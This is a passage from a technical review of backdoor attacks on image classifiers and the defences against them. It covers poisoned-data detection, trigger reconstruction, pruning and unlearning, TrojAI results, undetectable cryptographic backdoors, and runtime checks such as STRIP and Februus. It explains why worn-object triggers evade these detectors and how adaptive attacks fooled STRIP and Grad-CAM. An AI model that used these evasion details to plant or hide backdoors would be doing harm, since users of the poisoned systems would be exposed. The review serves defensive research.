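The poisoned pictures themselves help to determine $v$. If a share $\rho$ of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned picture lies a distance $G$ from the average clean one, the gap adds $\rho(1-\rho)G^2$ to the variance in the direction from one average to the other. Once this exceeds the ordinary variation among the pictures by enough, $v$ points roughly along the gap. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores then separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean pictures, provided that

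$$\rho < \tfrac12 \quad \text{and} \quad G^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\rho},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group in any direction. With 10% of the class poisoned, the gap has to be at least $7.7\sigma$, and with 5% it has to be about $11\sigma$. Rarer poison therefore has to look more different for the proof to apply.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using triggers as small as a single pixel. In most runs with 250 poisoned pictures among the 5,000 clean ones in a class, it missed ten or fewer. The worst run missed 57, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies a similar score in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

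A small trigger can still be a problem for methods of this kind. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean pictures do not separate well when the pattern is subtle, as in a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. The results of Tran and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the attack and on how the method measures the difference.

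With real objects as triggers, the spectral method caught 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs. When Wenger and colleagues removed the flagged photographs and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points.

### Why real objects are harder to detect

Both methods work only if the network represents poisoned and clean pictures differently. Wenger and colleagues argue that this does not hold for physical triggers because the network already has features that respond to such objects. Ordinary photographs contain glasses, scarves and marks on the skin, but no coloured block of pixels in the corner. As evidence, they found correlations between 0.33 and 0.86 when comparing activations for clean photographs with those for photographs showing a trigger. A perfect correlation would be 1, so the overlap is considerable for some objects and modest for others.

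*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) offers some support for the argument that Activation Clustering misses a trigger made from features that the network learned from ordinary data. The researchers searched unpoisoned networks for patterns that act like triggers, added the patterns to pictures, and applied Activation Clustering. The sets that contained these pictures had the same range of scores as sets of clean pictures.

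However, the test with real objects also violated the spectral method's assumption that less than half of the class is poisoned, and this alone could explain much of the failure. The target class contained about 143 poisoned photographs and only about 43 clean ones, so $\rho$ was about 0.77. The class average therefore lies closer to the poisoned photographs. Along the direction of the gap, a typical poisoned photograph is $0.23G$ from the average and a typical clean one is $0.77G$ from it, so the clean photograph's score is about 11 times as high and the method would remove clean photographs first.

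The same problem may have affected Activation Clustering, because two of its tests treat the smaller group as the poisoned one. That would explain why the method flagged clean photographs more often than poisoned ones.

This also makes the small effect of retraining less surprising. Removing 41% to 45% of 143 poisoned photographs leaves around 80, which would still make up about 16% of the training set even if the method had removed no clean pictures. Wenger and colleagues found that 15% to 25% was enough for the attack.

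A defender might not have needed either method, because counting the pictures per class would have pointed to the target class. It had more than four times as many pictures as any other, and most of them showed other people wearing the same object. The attacks with less than 1% poisoning described earlier would be a fairer test, because the poisoned pictures can be a minority even within the target class. The results also cover only ten people and defences from 2018 and 2019. They are good evidence that a method that works on digital squares won't necessarily work on worn objects, but weak evidence that no method can find such a backdoor.

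### Naming the object

Neural Cleanse returns a patch of pixels, which may look nothing like a real object. Raj and colleagues add a second stage that looks for an object a person could wear. Their paper appeared online in 2025, but the work dates from 2021.

The first stage searches for a pattern $v$ that sends clean pictures to class $t$ when added to them:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x + v),\, t\big) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2 \lVert v \rVert_1\Big].$$

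The last term keeps the pattern small, as in Neural Cleanse. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(v)$ measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, so the total variation term favours smooth, connected shapes over scattered dots. In the second stage, a program takes pictures of hats, sunglasses and other accessories and finds the position and size at which each best matches the pattern. It pastes each object onto clean faces at that position and size, then ranks the objects by how often the network classifies the faces as $t$.

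Raj and colleagues trained 50 face networks, each with a different accessory as trigger. They searched for the triggers in a collection of 50 similar but not identical accessories, such as a different model of red sunglasses. For 74% of the networks, the first five candidates included an object of the right kind and colour. When they skipped the first stage and tried every object at many positions and sizes, the figure was 56%. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered the figures to 68% and 38%, so the first stage helps more when the collection is larger.

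They also planted ten backdoors that responded only to two objects together, such as a red hat with a blue bow tie. The two-stage search ranked the right objects in its top five in only 20% of these cases, and the simpler search never did. But the objects that the two-stage search found activated the backdoor 89% of the time on average. For a defender who wants to know whether a backdoor exists, finding any working trigger is more useful than finding the original.

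It is harder to use the method to decide whether a network has a backdoor at all. On ten clean and ten poisoned networks, it detected 94% of the poisoned ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. (Ten networks cannot give exactly 94%, so the figure is presumably an average over several runs.) If one in a hundred models on offer had a backdoor, the chance that a flagged model was one of them would be

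$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.94}{0.01 \times 0.94 + 0.99 \times 0.5} \approx 1.9\% .$$

Raj and colleagues take the false alarms as a sign that the method also finds backdoors that arose by accident. They may be right, and a buyer might want to know about such backdoors, but she could hardly reject half of all models that nobody has tampered with.

The researchers pasted the triggers into both the training and test pictures, so they did not use photographs of people wearing the objects. The second stage also needs its collection to include something similar to the trigger. For example, it could find a flag sticker only if the collection included flags.

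### Removing the backdoor

Someone who finds poisoned pictures can delete them and retrain the classifier from scratch. For a digit classifier, Chen and colleagues found it quicker to correct the poisoned pictures' labels and continue training. This took 14 passes through the relabelled pictures, whereas retraining took 80 passes through the whole dataset. The error rate on a mix of clean and poisoned digits fell from about a third to between 0% and 1.6%, depending on the digit.

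Someone who has only the model must change its parameters to remove a backdoor. One option is pruning, which switches off neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method, switches off neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. It then briefly retrains, or fine-tunes, the network on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues found that this method quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign network.

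One defense uses a reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to prune, starting with those whose activity rises most when the trigger is present. In a traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The backdoor had worked with only the top 1% of those neurons kept, but disabling it took far more pruning because other neurons also contributed to it, though less strongly.

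The right layer to prune also varied. In the network that recognized 1,283 people, pruning the second-to-last layer lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%, because the backdoor and ordinary recognition relied on the same few neurons. Pruning an earlier layer removed the backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Pruning can also appear to succeed when it has failed, if the defender knows only the reconstructed trigger. In one face network, pruning cut the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

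Unlearning was the most effective method in these tests. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to some clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network on them for a single pass. The table compares this with a single pass on clean pictures alone.

| Network | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After unlearning | Clean accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
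| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

Clean fine-tuning barely affected the first four backdoors, which came from poisoned training data. By the slope formula given earlier, only pictures with the trigger change the trigger's weight. Unlearning works because pictures that have the trigger and correct labels reduce that weight. An attacker had planted the last two by computing a trigger to suit particular neurons and then retraining the network. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of backdoor depends on a few key neurons, so even ordinary training can disturb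 it.

All these repairs dealt with digital triggers. Unlearning a worn trigger would depend on how closely the reconstruction resembles the object, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the target class for the bandana and tattoos. A defender could skip the outlier rule and unlearn the reconstructed trigger of every class. When Wang and colleagues did this with a traffic-sign network that had a backdoor for each class, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%, though they did not try it with real objects.

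### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest organised effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. With NIST and other partners, the programme ran contests in which research teams submitted detectors and the organisers tested them on a hidden mixture of clean and backdoored models. The first round, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added object detectors, language models and other systems, and some rounds in 2024 asked teams to remove backdoors instead of only detecting them.

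Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has a reference set of other models, which a company that buys one face recogniser may lack. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew larger.

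The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted, like the antlers that made networks predict "deer". Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. Natural trojans make it hard to judge false alarms like those of Raj and colleagues, because a detector may have found a real weakness in a model that nobody attacked.

Removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. According to Reese and colleagues, the methods the teams tried can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. The near-zero success rates in the table above show only that one known trigger stopped working, and the defender of a real system doesn't know which trigger to test.

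### What the undetectability proof covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected with any realistic amount of computing. The proof assumes, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two main constructions. The first adds a hidden check to any classifier, which changes the answer when the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who can run the model but not look inside it cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. In the second construction, even a tester who has all the parameters and the training data cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. It applies to a simpler kind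 of network, in which some of the weights are random numbers that training does not change. The attacker chooses those numbers so that they look random but contain a secret pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can change the answer by slightly altering the input.

Unlike a sticker, a cryptographic signature must be present in the input's exact pixel values, so a camera's noise and compression would probably destroy it. Anyone who sees a sticker can copy it, whereas someone who sees inputs altered to carry a signature still cannot make new ones. A tester also cannot try every possible secret key, but she can paste a few thousand flags, hats and glasses onto faces in an afternoon. She doesn't need the exact object, because a backdoor that works in changing light and at different distances must respond to a range of similar patterns.

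The attacker in the proof also controls the training. An employee who adds mislabelled photographs cannot choose the network's random numbers, so the proof does not show that his backdoor is undetectable. The poor results on real objects are therefore due to the methods researchers have tried so far rather than a mathematical barrier.

The proof matters more to a buyer who doesn't trust the company that trained the model. Even a perfect test for sticker triggers could not certify that the model has no backdoor, because the company could have used one of the undetectable kinds. But the company would need to alter the image file after the camera has taken the picture to exploit that kind of backdoor.

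## Catching or removing the trigger while the system runs

A defender who cannot certify a model before deployment can still check each picture the running system receives. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to show the trigger to the camera, so the picture contains it, even if the defender doesn't know which part is the trigger. She can reject a suspicious picture, or try to remove the trigger and classify the rest.

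### Blending each picture with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a check on the fact that an input-agnostic trigger works on any picture. If someone superimposes a photo of Ben on a photo of Ana, an ordinary classifier becomes unsure or changes its answer. If Ana is wearing the trigger, the mixture contains the trigger too, and a backdoored classifier should still predict the target class. The check has four steps:

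1. Blend the incoming picture $x$ with each of $N$ clean pictures, drawn at random from a held-out set.
2. Classify every blend and record the probability of each class.
3. Compute how uncertain the classifier is about each blend, and take the average.
4. Refuse the picture if the average is below a threshold.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. With $p_{n,c}$ for the probability that the classifier gives class $c$ in blend $n$, and $K$ for the number of classes, the average is

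$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_{n,c}\,\log_2 p_{n,c}.$$

It is zero when the classifier is certain about every blend, and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 K$ when all classes look equally likely.

Suppose the earlier classifier, whose classes are Ana, Ben and the target, is tested with only two blends per photo. For a clean photo of Ana, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one blend and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in the other. The entropies are 1.49 and 1.16, so $H = 1.32$. When Ana wears the flag, the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 in one blend and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97 in the other. The entropies fall to 0.16 and 0.22, so $H = 0.19$. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept the clean photo and reject the one with the flag.

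The defender can set the threshold using only clean pictures. She computes $H$ for each one, fits a bell curve to the results, and picks the value that only 1% of clean pictures should fall below. That 1% is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean pictures that the system refuses.

Gao and colleagues explain the method by saying that predictions for a clean picture vary from blend to blend, but their formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend separately. A classifier that confidently answered "Ana" for one blend and "Ben" for the next would get an entropy near zero. This may be why the method had the most trouble with handwritten digits. Clean digits had an average entropy of about 0.2 out of a possible 3.32, compared with about 1 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which left less room for a threshold below the digits' entropies.

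### Turning the attack's strength against it

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each of five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 100 blends per picture. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check missed no triggered pictures in four cases and 1.85% in the fifth, a small square on handwritten digits. They write that the miss rate was always below 1% at this setting, which is wrong for the square. Some misses may not matter, because in one test most of the triggered pictures that passed the check no longer activated the backdoor.

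Large triggers cause problems for Neural Cleanse but caused none here. When the trigger was a faint cartoon covering the entire picture, every triggered picture still had lower entropy than any clean one, although the gap was tiny, between 0.0024 and 0.0035.

In the earlier model of class scores, a trigger that adds many points to the target's score still leaves the target with the highest score after the blend has changed the rest of the picture. The attacker wants such a strong trigger because it works on every face and in poor light, but it also makes the predictions suspiciously steady. If he weakens the trigger to avoid detection, it will fail on more pictures.

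A source-specific trigger partly avoids this trade-off, because blending in a picture from another class can stop it from working. Gao and colleagues planted one meant to work on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Triggered pictures still tended to have lower entropy than clean ones, but a defender with only clean pictures could not have set a reliable threshold to separate the two. The researchers conclude that their method appears ineffective against such triggers.

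Another attack targeted the check itself by training the network to give random answers to blends that contain the trigger. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time on unblended pictures, and the entropies of clean and triggered pictures became similar. But the training also pushed the entropies of clean pictures above 3.0, close to the maximum, and they no longer followed a bell curve. A defender would see these changes while setting the threshold, before any attack took place.

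### Why real objects fade

All these triggers were digital. Wenger and colleagues tested STRIP on their face-recognition networks, using photographs of people wearing real objects as triggers, and set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows how many of the triggered photographs STRIP caught.

| Object | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 41% |
| Bandana | 39% |
| White tape | 39% |
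| Dot stickers | 34% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 21% |
| Tattoo, outline | 11% |

STRIP did little better than chance on the outlined tattoo, since rejecting 5% of pictures at random would catch 5% of the attacks.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to fading. Digital triggers often have distinctive patterns and very bright pixels that remain visible in a blend, while real objects tend to disappear into the other picture. An equal blend averages the two pictures pixel by pixel, so a dark sunglass lens with a brightness of 20, on a scale from 0 to 255, becomes a medium grey of 120 where it overlaps a white wall with a brightness of 220. The weakened trigger then raises the target's score less, and the predictions spread over several people, as they do for a clean photograph.

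Faintness alone doesn't defeat the check, though. When Gao and colleagues made a digital trigger 90% transparent, the check missed only 0.1% of triggered pictures at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. They had trained their network on the transparent trigger, so it had learned to respond to a faint pattern. Wenger and colleagues trained their networks on solid objects in varying positions, so those networks had no training on faint triggers.

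The high poisoning rate may also have made STRIP less effective. About a third of the training photographs were labelled as the target, so the networks may have favoured the target even for blends of clean pictures. That would lower the entropy of clean pictures, and the defender would have to lower the detection threshold to keep false alarms at 5%. None of the work described here repeats the test with a poisoning rate below 1%, so it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to the trigger objects themselves.

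This performance is poor for an office entrance. If 1,000 employees pass the camera each day, a 5% false-alarm rate means 50 false alarms, and guards would probably stop taking them seriously. An attacker wearing the trigger sunglasses would still have a 59% chance of passing on any one attempt.

### Cutting out the trigger and filling the hole

Februus, the defence that Doan and colleagues tested on their flag stickers and other triggers, removes the most influential part of every picture, fills the hole, and passes the result to the classifier. It doesn't first check whether the picture is suspicious.

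To find that part, it uses a heat map called Grad-CAM. Inside an image network, each feature of the last convolutional layer has a map $a_i$, a coarse grid of numbers recording where in the picture the feature responds. Let $s_c$ be the score of the predicted class, and let $Z$ be the number of positions in the grid. The weight of each feature is the average effect of its map on that score,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_i^{kl}},$$

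and the heat map is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$\text{heat} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i\, a_i\Big).$$

The flag's position gets a high value on the heat map if a feature responds to the flag and a stronger response raises the target's score. The program scales the map from 0 to 1 and covers every area above a cut-off with a grey box. The defender chooses the cut-off once, in advance, to remove as much as possible while lowering accuracy on clean pictures by less than two percentage points.

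Leaving the grey boxes in place would lower accuracy by up to 10%, so a generative network fills them in. Doan and colleagues trained it on pictures with randomly placed holes. As it learned to fill the holes, two other networks learned to distinguish the filled pictures from real ones, one using the whole picture and the other only the filled patch. This training needs clean pictures but no labels, so the defender can easily collect many of them.

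| Dataset | Attack success before and after repair | Accuracy on clean pictures before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100%, 0.25% | 90.79%, 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 100%, 0.00% | 96.78%, 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100%, 0.12% | 97.04%, 95.60% |
| Faces | 100%, 0.00% | 91.86%, 91.79% |

Doan and colleagues describe the changes on clean pictures as small variations, which is fair for the faces, but on traffic signs the network makes about 50% more errors. Oddly, it classified repaired signs more accurately when they had carried a trigger, at 96.64% on the German signs and 96.98% on the Belgian ones. This is likely because the heat map highlights the sticker on a triggered sign, which isn't needed to identify the sign, while on a clean sign it highlights the most informative part.

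The repair worked less well on the source-specific backdoor, where the attack success rate fell from 97.95% to 15.24%. The network classified 83.61% of the repaired pictures correctly, below its usual 90.72%. Since the target's score in this backdoor depends on both the flag and the wearer's face, the heat map may spread over both, and the repair may then leave part of the flag in place. Cutting out a larger area would lower the success rate further, but it would also lower the accuracy.

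Removing a large trigger can block the attack but still lower accuracy. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a traffic-sign picture, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy on the repaired signs fell to 80.61% because the generator had to fill in too much of the picture.

An attacker who controls the training can also try to keep the trigger out of the heat map. When Doan and colleagues tried this, strong versions of the attack succeeded less often and made the network less accurate, and the network's average confidence in its answers fell below 20%. A defender could notice such low confidence on her own clean pictures.

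These triggers were digital, so the results don't show how well Februus would remove a worn object. Sunglasses seem especially difficult because the generator could fill in a convincing pair of eyes but has no information about the wearer's own. A stop sign is easier to restore because every stop sign has the same design.

### When a system can refuse

A face-recognition door lock can reject a suspicious image and require a badge or call a guard. This stops an impersonator and delays a legitimate employee by a few seconds. Doan and colleagues argue that a self-driving car often can't reject an image this way, because it must act in time whether or not the sign in front of it carries a trigger.

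Refusing to classify a suspicious image can even help the attacker. If he wants a car to miss a stop sign, discarding every picture of the sign has that effect. Similarly, if a watchlist camera rejects a wanted man's image, he goes unidentified unless somebody stops him and checks his identity. A car could respond to a refusal by slowing down or relying on its map, but then anyone with the right sticker could slow down traffic.

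Repair can hide an attack. If the car reads the repaired stop sign correctly, nobody learns that the model has a backdoor. The system could avoid this by classifying each picture before and after the repair and recording every case where the answer changes.

In a car, false alarms also accumulate over frames. In the earlier example, a camera recorded about 86 frames of one sign. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent frames, the chance of at least one false alarm per sign is $1 - 0.99^{86} \approx 58\%$, so the system would have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting. *TMT* (2026), which deals with robots that follow spoken or written instructions, accounts for this accumulation by measuring false alarms per run, counting a clean run with even one alarm as a false rejection. It also requires the detector to raise a true alarm soon after the trigger appears.

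Both older methods, STRIP and Februus, are fast enough for a car, at least on the small networks in the tests. Doan and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for self-driving systems. With ten blends, which were enough for traffic signs, STRIP added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds by itself. Februus took between 6 and 30 milliseconds.

### Repair with large image models

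Februus needs access to the network's internal values and a generator trained for the task. More recent methods replace that generator with large, general-purpose image models and work even if the defender can only send images to the classifier and see its outputs.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method that divides the picture into regions with a segmentation model, which outlines objects and their parts. TRIM then fills in one region at a time and classifies the picture again. If the predicted class changes, that region may contain the trigger, and TRIM removes it from the final version of the picture.

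Covering Ana's face would also change the answer, so TRIM skips any region larger than a quarter of the picture, assuming it is the main subject. A bandana in a tightly cropped face photograph might exceed that limit and go undetected. Wearing two triggers at once could also defeat the method, because covering only one leaves the answer unchanged. In a test with two triggers, the attack success rate still fell from 91.6% to 3.5%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy warn that other combinations may get through.

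Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 91.9% to 85.8%. On larger photographs, the average success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. The initial 78.5% is low because one of the five attacks did no better than chance on these photographs, succeeding about 10% of the time. TRIM did worst against triggers that differ from picture to picture, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

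In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) blur each picture to break up any trigger, without looking for one first, then use a text-to-image model to redraw the picture. A separate image-tagging model guides the redrawing by listing what the original contains, such as "church", "tower" and "sky". In their example, a backdoored classifier mistook a church with a trigger for a dog, but "dog" was not among the tags. The defender has to trust that the tagging model has no backdoor.

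SemPurify, which redraws every picture, reduced average attack success to between 1.2% and 3.2% on three datasets. On traffic signs, it lowered clean accuracy from 98.1% to 90.8%, while BDMAE, an older method that refills only the areas it flags as suspicious, kept clean accuracy at 97.3%. When the trigger was a small patch on a traffic sign, which is the case most like a sticker, both methods reduced attack success to below 0.5%, but the classifier read about 97% of the triggered signs correctly after BDMAE and 93% after SemPurify. BDMAE failed when the trigger was a faint image spread over the whole sign, and 98.2% of those attacks still succeeded.

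Yu and colleagues also tested the simplest repair, shrinking and shifting the picture. As in Li and colleagues' tests, this did little to stop a CIFAR-10 backdoor trained on varied triggers, and the attack still succeeded 91.1% of the time.

| Method | Result | Time per picture | Cost on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Accepts or refuses | About 6 ms | 1% refused in the main tests |
| Februus | Repairs | 6 to 30 ms | 0.1 to 1.7 points of accuracy |
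| SemPurify | Repairs | 510 ms | 2.4 to 7.3 points |
| TRIM, with a diffusion model | Repairs | 5,870 ms for each region it redraws | 4.8 points |

The times come from different graphics processors and picture sizes, but the gaps between them are too wide for that to matter much. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres while SemPurify repairs one picture, and about 80 metres while TRIM redraws one region. TRIM can use a much faster filling method that takes 20 milliseconds, and it stores regions it has already checked so it can skip them later. However, its results on larger photographs come from the slow version.

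Removing the trigger is harder in cars, because their detectors must locate each object as well as classify it. *ODPure* (2026) points out that repair methods designed for classifiers usually apply a fixed strength of blurring or noise. Too little leaves the trigger intact, and too much destroys the sharp edges a detector needs to place its bounding boxes.

These papers report no results for TRIM or SemPurify on photographed triggers. Each method's evaluation includes an attack with "physical" in its name, but software adds the trigger to the image file as a small patch. The test by Wenger and colleagues is therefore the only one of these that used real objects, and it covers only detection. Real objects could be a particular problem for SemPurify, which is designed to preserve whatever the tagging model recognises. If the tags for a photograph include "sunglasses", the image model may well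 draw the sunglasses back in.
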